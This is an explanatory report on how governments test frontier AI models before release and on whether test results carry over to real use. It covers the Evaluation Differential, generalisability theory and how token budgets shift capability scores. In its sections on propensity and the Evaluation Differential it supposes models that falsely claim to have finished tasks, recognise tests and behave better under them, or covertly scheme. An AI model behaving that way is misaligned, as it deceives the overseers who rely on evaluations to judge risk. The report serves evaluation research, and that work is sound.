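# Government testing of frontier AI models before release: which measured properties carry over to other tests and to real use

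## How governments test AI models before release

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Only a few companies can afford to build them. Several of the large American developers let a government laboratory examine a new model before they release it, a practice usually called pre-deployment evaluation. The testers check whether the model could help somebody break into computer networks or make a weapon, how it behaves when it works alone, and whether its protections against misuse work.

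Before a model is released, almost nobody outside the company has used it. Officials have to judge from test results what will happen once millions of people use it, and businesses use it with their own software and data. How reliable that judgment is depends on what the testers measured and how they measured it. Testing practices differ considerably between countries.

### The British and American testing bodies

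The British government announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the AI safety summit it hosted at Bletchley Park. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and it is usually called the UK AISI. It is a research body inside a government department and has no regulatory powers, so it cannot demand a model from a company or stop a release. Developers give it access by agreement, as Microsoft did in May 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

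Its American counterpart, founded under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum agreeing to give the institute access to major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST. The name has since changed again, and the centre's NIST page is now headed *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for all AI. Most of the centre's published work still carries the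 name CAISI.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Insurance Journal reported that officials had become alarmed by the hacking abilities of Mythos, a new Anthropic model. CAISI also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the new administration's directives. NIST reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST did not separate tests before release from tests after it, so the number done before release is probably lower.

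The same announcement says that developers frequently give CAISI versions of a model with reduced or removed safeguards, meaning any training, filter or monitoring meant to stop harmful use. This lets testers see what the model can do without spending time working around its refusals. But the tested model then differs from the one customers will get, which matters when interpreting any CAISI result.

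Specialists from other parts of government take part in CAISI's testing through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group on AI and national security that had members from more than 10 agencies by May 2026. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, but CAISI leads only the unclassified evaluations, under a mandate that specifically names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

The US centre is also small and unsettled. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November 2026 Associated Press report carried by ABC News, put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. One director lasted only days in April 2026. The next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been standing in since. Two former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the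 White House could alter or mute findings, while others think the closer tie might bring the centre more money and influence.

### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The order is mostly about hacking. He gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models have reached it, after consulting White House advisers and the head of CISA.

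Besides the benchmark, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A participating developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government then jointly choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

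Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer far less and still be within the framework. The period ends when the model is released to the trusted partners, which may be well before its public release. The order also states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence or permit for new models. NIST is consulted on the framework's design but has no named role in deciding which models it covers, even though its centre had by then completed those 40-odd evaluations.

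It is less clear how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. Later in June the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told employees in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model". Shortly before, Anthropic had withdrawn access to two of its frontier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over a directive from the Commerce Department, a step Axios called rare. A company facing such requests or directives may find it hard to decline an invitation to be tested.

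The order also affected what the public can see. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported a week after Trump signed it that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies put the order into effect. On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House directors about the pause. In the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), he praised the centre's public comparisons of Chinese and American models. The pause was only partial, since CAISI's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June, and in November the centre asked for comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). (Uplift is the extra help that a person gets from a model.) Reporting on how American models perform, which is the most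 relevant to American users, seems to have stopped.

The agencies met their deadline. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Its tests are meant to measure the offensive hacking ability of frontier models, Stanciuc (2026) reported the next day in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The metrics and reporting requirements remained undisclosed, according to Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests* (2026). The White House previewed the document to selected technology companies. It largely left out smaller developers and those that publish their models openly, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

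In September, more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish it. The press also reported that month on a request for US agencies to test new models before the UK does. If developers comply, the UK AISI may have less time to test each model before release, and shorter tests usually find less.

#### The argument over secrecy

The most developed criticism of the order comes from Mingyan Liu, who objects in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Without outside validation, Liu argues, nobody with the right expertise can catch a mistake. A badly chosen threshold could let a dangerous model pass as ordinary, or hold up a harmless one, and the public would not find out.

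There are good reasons to keep such tests secret. Public test tasks tend to end up in the text used to train the next model, so a high score may reflect memory more than skill. A developer who knows the exact threshold can tune a model to score just below it. Publishing a list of the attacks a model can carry out would help attackers. Companies that hand over unreleased products also want their trade secrets protected, and the order provides for this.

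These are good reasons for hiding the tasks and the detailed results, but much weaker reasons for hiding who is tested, for how long, and what follows from the label. In a letter quoted in Gold (2026), *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, the coalition asks for "the parameters of the process", which could be published without revealing any test. Liu's remedy would also keep the benchmark classified. Federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers, would act as outside assessors, and officials with security clearance would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that this adds time and cost, but both seem modest given that no outsider can currently check whether a score on the NSA's benchmark has anything to do with hacking in the real world.

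#### The September accord

The administration's next move was an accord that Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It did not concern government testing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

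The accord had no dates until the companies met the president's AI task force in early December. They then agreed to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls, all by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The published commitments don't specify whether an auditor would repeat some of the tests that governments run or only check that the company has followed its own procedures.

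### The European Union and China

European Union law makes developers responsible for testing. Under the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" if its capabilities are among the most advanced, and the law presumes this once training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine providers followed a year later. A code of practice from July 2025, which companies may sign to show that they comply, gives more detail on testing methods. Signatories agree to test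 models with tools and software comparable to those expected in real use, and in many cases to bring in independent evaluators. No EU body tests every model before release, but Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model itself if the provider's information is insufficient or if it suspects a systemic risk.

China tests services more than models. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a provider whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities. A technical document of February 2024, TC260-003, set out the details until a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, the provider assembles at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, including political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. At least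 90% of the answers in a random sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The service must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample of harmless ones, so a provider cannot pass by refusing everything. Because each provider writes its own questions, two services with the same pass rate may have faced tests of different difficulty.

### What the tests measure

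Behind these regimes lie three different kinds of measurement, and a result for one of them can be a poor guide to the others.

A model's capability is what it can do when it is set up to perform as well as possible. A tester who wants to know whether a model can break into a company network gives it good tools, plenty of computing power and several attempts, and rewrites the instructions when it gets stuck. This effort is called elicitation. Success is stronger evidence than failure, because a model that succeeds without cheating has the capability, while a failure may mean either that the model cannot do the task or that the tester did not try hard enough.

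Propensity is how often a model behaves in a certain way when nothing forces it to. For example, an AI agent (a model that carries out a job in many steps by itself) may find halfway through that the job is impossible, and then either report this or claim to have finished. Almost any model can make the false claim, so a propensity test measures how often it does. That rate depends on the situations the tester chooses, and it may well be different in real use if the jobs are longer or more frustrating than the test jobs.

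The strength of a model's safeguards is how much time, skill or persistence it takes to get harmful help from the model despite them. Testers measure this by playing the attacker and recording how far they get. A model that knows a great deal about dangerous chemistry may still be hard to misuse until somebody finds a way around its filters. The developer can also change the filters after the test without changing the underlying model, and the old result then no longer describes the product.

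The American order covers only capability. China's filing test mainly measures what the finished service says and refuses with its filters in place, so the results reflect both propensity and safeguards. The European duties are broad enough to cover capability, propensity and safeguards. Much of CAISI's work concerns capability in models with some or all of their safeguards removed. A reader who sees that a model "passed a government test" therefore learns little without knowing which of these properties the test measured.

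### A standardised test and a test under operating conditions

The other large difference is the setting. In a hypothetical example, one model has one task, which is to find and repair security flaws in software.

A standardised evaluation of this might use 100 small programs, each with a single known flaw. Every model gets the same instructions, the same few tools on an isolated computer, and the same token budget, which limits how much text it can read and write per attempt and so roughly limits the computing it can use. An automatic check then tests whether the flaw is gone and the program still works. If a model repairs 70 of the 100, that score can be compared with another model's 55 or last year's 30, because only the model has changed. Another laboratory can repeat the test and should get a similar score, and an official can set a threshold if one is needed. The NSA's benchmark presumably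 works roughly like this, since a threshold would make little sense if each model faced different tasks.

Now suppose a hospital group wants the same model to maintain its patient-records system. The hospital group is the operator, the organisation that puts the model into use. Its operating conditions are the instructions, tools, safeguards, users and data with which it runs the model. The group has written its own instructions, and the model works through a scaffold, software that gives it tools and splits the job into parts. The developer's filters sometimes block a legitimate repair because it resembles an attack. The code is old and very large, with an unknown number of flaws, and an engineer has to approve each change. Testers who reproduce these conditions will care less about a score out of 100 than about how many repairs the engineers accept, how many false alarms they have to review,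 and whether the model alters files it should have left alone.

The 70% does not directly predict any of those figures. The hospital's results could be worse, because real code is messier and the filters interfere, or better, because its scaffold and budget are more generous than the standard ones. The second kind of test is more useful for the hospital's decision, and armed forces have long required similar tests before buying weapons. But it is slow and expensive. Its result is little guide to how the model will perform at a bank that uses it differently, and it starts to go out of date as soon as the hospital rewrites its instructions or the developer updates the model.

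Governments that test models before release also face the problem that most of the conditions of real use do not exist yet. A hospital that might later use the model, for example, has not written its instructions. Testers can imitate a typical customer, but they may guess wrong. To test for misuse, they can imitate an attacker, and the models that developers send to CAISI with protections stripped out are useful for this. These models suggest what someone who had bypassed every protection might be able to do, although the estimate depends on how well testers elicit the model's capabilities. They are of little help in predicting how the model will perform in the hospital, because staff there will not use that version.

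According to NIST, CAISI has signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, to support evaluations when federal bodies procure AI. By the time of a purchase, the customer and its purpose are known, so a tester can examine how that customer's instructions, data and staff will affect the result.

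## What it means for a test result to carry over

A test result carries over, or transfers, when what testers measured in one setting also holds in another, such as a second laboratory's version of the same test or real use after release. How well pre-release tests predict a model's later performance and risks is still an open research question, according to *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman on CAISI's research blog. One feature of a result can carry over while another does not.

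### Rates, order, verdicts and direction of change

Suppose testers tell three models never to reveal customers' personal details and count how often each model breaks the rule. After release, an operator makes the same count in real use.

| Model | Breaks the rule in the test | Breaks the rule in real use | Real rate divided by test rate | Against a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 6% | 3 | passes the test, fails in use |
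| B | 4% | 9% | 2.25 | passes the test, fails in use |
| C | 8% | 20% | 2.5 | fails both |

The rates do not carry over, so an operator who relies on the test will expect 20,000 breaches in a million uses of model A but see 60,000.

The order of the models carries over. A is the best and C the worst in both settings, so the rank correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree on a scale from -1 to 1, is 1. A buyer who only wants the best of the three can rely on the test. But agreement on three models is only weak evidence that the test ranks models well in general, because two unrelated rankings of three models match exactly one time in six.

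The verdict against the 5% limit carries over only for C. An official would have approved A and B based on the test, but both exceed the limit in use. Whether a verdict carries over also depends on the limit chosen. All three models would pass in both settings with a limit of 25% and fail in both with a limit of 1%, although the test rates would be just as far from the rates in use.

Developers also want to know whether a new version is better than the last one. Suppose an update to B lowers its rate from 4% to 3% in the test but raises it from 9% to 11% in use, perhaps because the training included situations much like the test. The direction of change does not carry over, even though A, the new B and C still rank in the same order in both settings. A test with a good record of ranking different companies' models may therefore still mislead a developer about an update, especially when the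 two versions differ slightly.

If the rates carry over exactly, so do the order, the verdict and the direction, but a correct order or verdict is weak evidence about the rates. If the ratio between the real rate and the test rate were stable, testers could correct for it. In the example, the real rate is at most three times the test rate, so a test limit of about 1.7% would have kept every approved model under 5% in use, though all three models would have failed. But testers can learn that ratio only from models already in use, and the next model may have a different one.

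Image recognition has a well-known example of a ranking carrying over from one test to another. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) compares how well programs recognise objects in a standard set of test photographs and in a new set. On one of the easier versions of the new set, the 13 top-ranked programs each lost between 0.5 and 1 percentage point, and none moved more than one place. However, moving from one set of photographs to another is a much smaller change than moving from a test to use in a hospital.

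### Whether a test supports a claim

Specialists in educational and psychological testing discuss these problems under the heading of validity. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) treats validity as depending on the claim based on a test as well as on the test itself. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the test measured. For example, if a model accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, its score reasonably supports the conclusion that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. The same score is poor support for the claim that the model reasons like a human expert, because human reasoning includes common sense and adaptability, which Olympiad problems reveal little about.

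*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) divides the problem for frontier models into construct, ecological and inference validity. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to. The privacy test would lack it if model A kept customers' details secret only because it was bad at searching the database. Model A's 2% would then reflect weak search skills more than obedience, and a more capable successor might reveal far more.

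Ecological validity is the degree to which test conditions resemble those of real use. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) criticises "sterile" tests, in which a model answers a single prompt, because real work rarely happens that way. For example, a customer who wants somebody else's address may ask five times and invent a family emergency. If testers ask only once, the disclosure rate they measure may be accurate for single requests but far too low for customer service.

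Inference validity concerns whether a test result supports the conclusion drawn from it. A developer might correctly report that a model broke a rule in 2% of test runs, then call the model safe for customer service without giving any reason why the 2% should hold there. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, express this as the formula M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M supports an inference I only together with assumptions A. They recommend stating the intended conclusion, listing the conditions under which it would follow, collecting evidence for and against each, and narrowing the conclusion to fit that evidence.

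Even the most modest inference, that a result will hold on new questions of the same kind, depends on certain conditions. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three that are together sufficient: the test data are independent of the model (so its developer has not trained it on them), the questions are drawn independently from a single population, and there are enough of them. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 makes a related distinction between a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions and its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is more uncertain because the benchmark could have included different questions. Using data from 22 models, NIST found that two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the population. Their order may then change on a fresh set of questions, even with the same instructions, tools and scoring.

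Real use differs from a test in much more than the questions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe an "evaluation gap" between tests before release and performance in real use. In one experiment they cite, language models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models, so a government that checked only the benchmarks would have missed the problem.

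A score can carry over perfectly and still be a poor measure of risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that risk combines the likelihood and severity of harm, and that a capability test measures neither directly. They see little guidance so far on how to estimate risk from a capability score.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses these ideas to grade claims. It treats a claim as speculative if the evidence for it is insufficient on any one of several kinds of validity, even if the evidence is good on the others.

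### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe and colleagues also propose a way to measure part of the gap, which they call the Evaluation Differential (ED). An auditor gives a model the same tasks in two kinds of context. One looks like a test, and the other imitates ordinary use as closely as possible, with the instructions, tools and formatting that the model would meet there. The auditor scores the same behaviour in both and subtracts:

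ED = P_T − P_D

P_T is the average score in the test-like contexts and P_D is the average in the use-like ones (D for deployment). If models A, B and C had faced the same tasks in both settings, their differentials would be -4, -5 and -12 percentage points, where a negative value means the model breaks the rule more often in use. In practice, customers bring different tasks from the testers, so comparing test and use directly mixes the effect of the tasks with the effect of the context. Isolating the effect of the context requires the same tasks and the same scoring in both settings. With different scoring, a stricter judge in one setting could produce a difference even if the model behaved the same way in both.

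The framework is a response to evidence that models sometimes recognise tests, but the definition does not require a model to recognise the test. The model may simply be reacting to longer instructions or a different format.

To compare different behaviours, the framework also has a normalised form:

nED = ED / (σ_pool + ε)

Here σ_pool is the typical spread of individual scores, calculated as the square root of the average of the two settings' variances, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by almost zero. If each run is scored only on whether the model broke the rule, nED is about -0.2 for both A and B and -0.35 for C. By the usual conventions for effect sizes, 0.2 is small, although A breaks the rule three times as often in use as in the test. The normalised figure can therefore be too reassuring for rare and serious behaviour. Vishwarupe and colleagues ask auditors to report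 both figures and treat the plain difference as the main one for policy.

They also prove that an average over both kinds of context cannot reveal the differential. One model might break a rule in every test and never in use, while another breaks it half the time in both. With equal numbers of runs in each context, both models average 50%, but the differential is 100 points for the first and zero for the second. More runs would make the average more precise but would not distinguish the two models.

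#### What happens to a safety claim

The effect of a differential depends on the kind of claim. If a model did a task in a test, the claim that it can do that task under those conditions holds, however it behaves elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues call such a claim "ED-stable". A claim about how often a model does something becomes weaker, or "ED-degraded", but the test rate can still serve as an upper or lower bound if the auditor knows the direction of the difference.

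A claim about a limit is "ED-inverted" when the opposite is true in use. In the paper's example, a model schemes (covertly works against its instructions) in 5% of test runs, against a limit of 10%. If the differential is -20 points, the rate in use is 25%, which is over the limit. A pass holds only if the rate rises in use by no more than the margin by which the model passed. Model A passed its 5% limit by 3 points, but its rate rose by 4 points in use, so it exceeded the limit. A claim is "ED-undetermined" when nobody can estimate the differential, which may happen because the auditor lacks access or because the task has no realistic counterpart outside the test.

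The paper sets out an audit procedure called TRACE, short for Test-Recognition Audit for Claim Evaluation:

1. Write down the safety claim word for word, along with the behaviour, the scoring, any limit, the model version and the intended use.
2. Build the test-like and use-like contexts, and ask people who do not know which is which to tell them apart. Their answers help to identify the cues that a model might react to.
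3. Collect other evidence that the model responds to the setting, such as remarks in its output about being tested.
4. Repeat the test tasks in the use-like contexts and estimate the differential. Then remove the suspicious cues one at a time to see which of them matter.
5. Narrow the claim to what the evidence supports, and report the original and the narrowed claim side by side.

The original claim about model A might be that it breaks the privacy rule in fewer than 5% of uses. The narrowed claim would be that it broke the rule in 2% of runs under the stated test conditions and in 6% under the audit's simulated customer-service conditions.

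The TRACE framework has not yet been used in an audit with a frontier laboratory. Vishwarupe and colleagues have applied it only to three published incidents, using what the developers had disclosed. Its weakest point is probably the imitation of ordinary use. Before release, auditors can only guess what ordinary use will look like, so the differential compares two artificial settings. A developer who alone decides what counts as ordinary use could also choose conditions under which the model does well. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore want auditors to try several versions of ordinary use and let outsiders challenge them. Even an audit that cannot produce a number would make the developer specify its claims, which are often vague in safety reports.

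### Generalisability theory

Generalisability theory, a branch of statistics, deals with how many settings a test should include. Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed it in the 1960s and 1970s to find out how far a person's score depended on the particular examiner, questions or day. In AI testing, models take the place of people, and the settings can be different wordings of the instructions, scaffolds or sets of tasks.

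Testers run every model in every setting and divide the variation in the scores into parts. Some models do better than others on average across the settings, and this variance is V_model. Some settings are harder than others for every model. And some models do unusually well or badly in particular settings, which is the interaction between model and setting. In the simplest design random error cannot be separated from the interaction, so V_interaction includes both. The generalisability coefficient for an average over n settings is

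G(n) = V_model / (V_model + V_interaction / n)

G runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the expected correlation between the models' average scores in one random draw of n settings and their averages in another. If V_model is 4 and V_interaction is 12, one setting gives 4 / (4 + 12) = 0.25, so a ranking from a single setting mostly reflects that setting. Four settings give 4 / (4 + 3) = 0.57, and twelve give 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.80.

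*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) treats a G of 0.80 as adequate for decisions about individual models and 0.70 as adequate for decisions about groups. With these variances, reaching 0.70 requires seven settings. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found a G of 0.251 for real safety tests, with an uncertainty range from 0 to 0.879.

The formula leaves out the difficulty of a setting, because a setting that is equally hard for every model does not change their order. Difficulty does change their rates, and therefore the verdicts. For verdicts, *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) recommends the dependability coefficient, which adds the variance between settings to the error. In the invented privacy results, treating the test and real use as two settings gives variances of about 22 between models, 21 between settings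 and 9.5 for the interaction, though six numbers are far too few for a serious estimate. For a single setting, G is then 0.70 but dependability is only 0.42. A test can therefore be fairly good at comparing models and still be a poor basis for deciding whether any of them meets a limit.

Kishore also shows why varying a test is more useful than repeating it. In a simulation, three language models each score 120 pieces of writing, five times with each of four wordings of the same instructions. Repeated runs with the same model and wording agree very closely, at 0.91 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But G for one run is only 0.74 when differences between models and wordings count as error. Five runs with the same model and wording raise it to 0.78. Four runs spread over two models and two wordings cost less and raise it to 0.88.

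#### What the formula assumes

The most important assumption is that the tested settings are like a random sample of the settings where the models will be used. If a laboratory tests models in twelve versions of the same short, tidy exercise and gets a G coefficient of 0.80, it can expect a thirteenth version to rank them similarly. It cannot infer from that coefficient that they would rank similarly in a hospital or a bank.

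A flaw common to all the settings can even raise G. Kishore built one into the simulation by making all three scoring models favour longer answers. The models agreed with one another and with human raters, so the usual checks looked good. The bias showed up only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human scores with answer length. Safety tests would have the same problem if every setting contained a cue that made some models behave better than usual. Those models would improve consistently across the settings, and the formula would count the improvement as a real difference between models.

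The variances are also uncertain when there are few settings or models, and they depend on which models take part. Adding very bad models usually raises V_model, and therefore G, without improving the test. Conversely, G was only 0.60 on one safety measure in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* because almost all the models scored near the maximum, not because the raters disagreed.

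If a test leaves out the setting where a model will be used, more runs in the tested settings do not make up for the omission. Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026) study this problem in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, using experiments on small loans in six countries to predict the effect of such loans in Bosnia and Herzegovina. They use nine terms to describe how lending conditions differ. Six countries allow at most five independent comparisons, so the data cannot determine all nine terms, however many households take part in each country.

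The same difficulty can arise in AI tests with only two features. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2% of short sessions without tools and in 8% of long sessions with tools. Together, tools and length add 6 points, but the two tests cannot show how much each contributes. An operator who plans short sessions with tools could get any rate from 2% to 8%, even assuming that the two effects add up and neither lowers the rate. Boyarsky and colleagues handle such gaps by assuming a limit on how much each feature can matter and calculating the range that remains. If neither tools nor length can add more than 4 points, the operator's rate must be between 4% and 6%. The operator could then conclude that tools make the model worse, but would not know whether it would meet a 5% limit.

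## Capability scores under different computing budgets and model versions

Inference compute is the computing power a model uses to work on a task, as opposed to the computing power used to train it. Testers limit it with a token budget (a token is a word or part of a word). A model may fail a task only because it ran out of budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much scores rise as the budget increases.

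### How the UK study varied the budget

All five researchers work at the UK AISI. They tested three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 series (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), which the companies released between May 2025 and March 2026. The six models took tasks from five benchmarks:

- TerminalBench: 86 jobs that a model carries out by typing commands on a computer
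- SWE-Bench Pro: 100 changes to real software projects
- FrontierMath: 12 expert-level mathematics problems
- HealthBench Hard: 100 medical conversations, marked against criteria that physicians wrote
- Humanity's Last Exam: 100 expert questions from many disciplines, without the multiple-choice ones, which a model with many attempts could get right by guessing

Every model used the same simple scaffold and had ten runs at each task. In five of those runs, the software reported after each answer whether it was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and a fully correct answer ended the run. In the other five, the software reported only that the answer had been saved.

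The researchers combined three ways of letting a model do more work. First, they raised the token budget to between 5 and 30 million tokens per run, depending on the benchmark. Second, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, the software replaced older text with a summary written by the model whenever a run passed 130,000 tokens. Third, they allowed up to 999 answers per run. After each answer, the software prompted the model to refine it or try something quite different, and stopped the run if three or more answers in a row were essentially the same.

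McFadyen and colleagues kept these methods simple on purpose and did not tailor them to any benchmark. A tester who put more effort into one benchmark could probably get higher scores.

They added existing results from two of the institute's hacking tests, which some of the same models and several others had taken under similar rules, always with feedback. One is a set of 71 "capture-the-flag" puzzles, each requiring a model to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden string. Ten models took these with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The other is The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking it over. It is a cyber range, a practice network built for attacks. A human would need about 20 hours to complete it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Five models attempted it with up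 to 100 million tokens.

### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The table compares the study's budgets with the largest budgets testers usually allow on each benchmark. Gains are averages over the six models, in percentage points except for HealthBench, which has its own points scale. The last column converts each gain to the gain per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's budget (tokens) | Gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
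|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | about 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench Hard | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

TerminalBench's small gain is misleading because the budget grew by only about a third, and scores were still climbing quickly when the tokens ran out. By contrast, HealthBench scores barely rose with a budget more than 600 times the usual one. The FrontierMath figure is very uncertain (the paper reports 11.7 ± 11.0), and with only 12 problems, each one is worth more than 8 points.

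The researchers count a score curve as flat if it is rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens at the end of the budget. By this standard, all six models on TerminalBench and all ten on the hacking puzzles were still improving at the limit. On HealthBench, all six had flattened out within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models flattened out early, while the later ones generally kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam, no model flattened out before the usual budget, so tests at that budget stop too early for every model in the study. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern.

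Letting models answer more than once raised scores on all five benchmarks. Between the first answer and the last, the share of runs with a correct answer rose by 6.4 percentage points on FrontierMath and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where further answers added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. Because more attempts create more chances for a wrong answer to be marked correct, the researchers checked the LLM judge that marked the exam against two stronger models. The judge had accepted 1 of 2,186 wrong answers and rejected 22 of 184 correct ones, so the exam scores are, if anything, slightly too low.

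A more serious reason to be careful with these gains is that a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even when the model had no way to identify which one. Somebody who asks a chatbot a medical question has no answer key and usually gets one reply. When the researchers scored only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

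How a tester divides the computing budget also affects the score. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter independent runs that had the same total token budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, but by only about 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models gained less, and three of them (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6) did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one. Two laboratories that both report a budget of 10 million tokens could therefore get quite different scores from the same model.

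### Newer models and the order of models

Newer models usually make better use of a large budget, mainly because they solve harder tasks and solve them more consistently. Between the oldest and newest release dates, the share of tasks that a model could solve at least twice rose by about 63 percentage points on FrontierMath and 49 on the hacking puzzles, but by less than 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Token savings were less consistent. On the 27 hacking puzzles that every model could solve, the newest model needed about 40% as many output tokens as the oldest, but there was no clear saving on Humanity's Last Exam.

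A test with a small fixed budget can miss much of the progress from one generation to the next. For The Last Ones, for example, the institute plots the average number of steps a model completes against the tokens it uses. The curves of older models such as GPT-4o flatten out early, while those of the newest models climb steeply after 1 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. If the test stopped at 1 million tokens, a strong new model would look much closer to an old one than it does at 100 million.

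The ranking of models can also change with the token budget. On the hacking puzzles, newer models almost always scored higher than older ones at 50 million tokens, and the rank correlation between release date and score was 0.94. But older models quite often needed fewer tokens to reach a 5% success rate, and the correlation between release date and tokens needed was only -0.36. Together, these correlations imply that at least a dozen of the 45 pairs of models switch order between a very small budget and the full one. Some of the early leads may be chance, since 5% of 71 puzzles is only three or four. Even so, a ranking from a small budget is not a reliable guide to which model is the most dangerous in the hands of a well-funded attacker.

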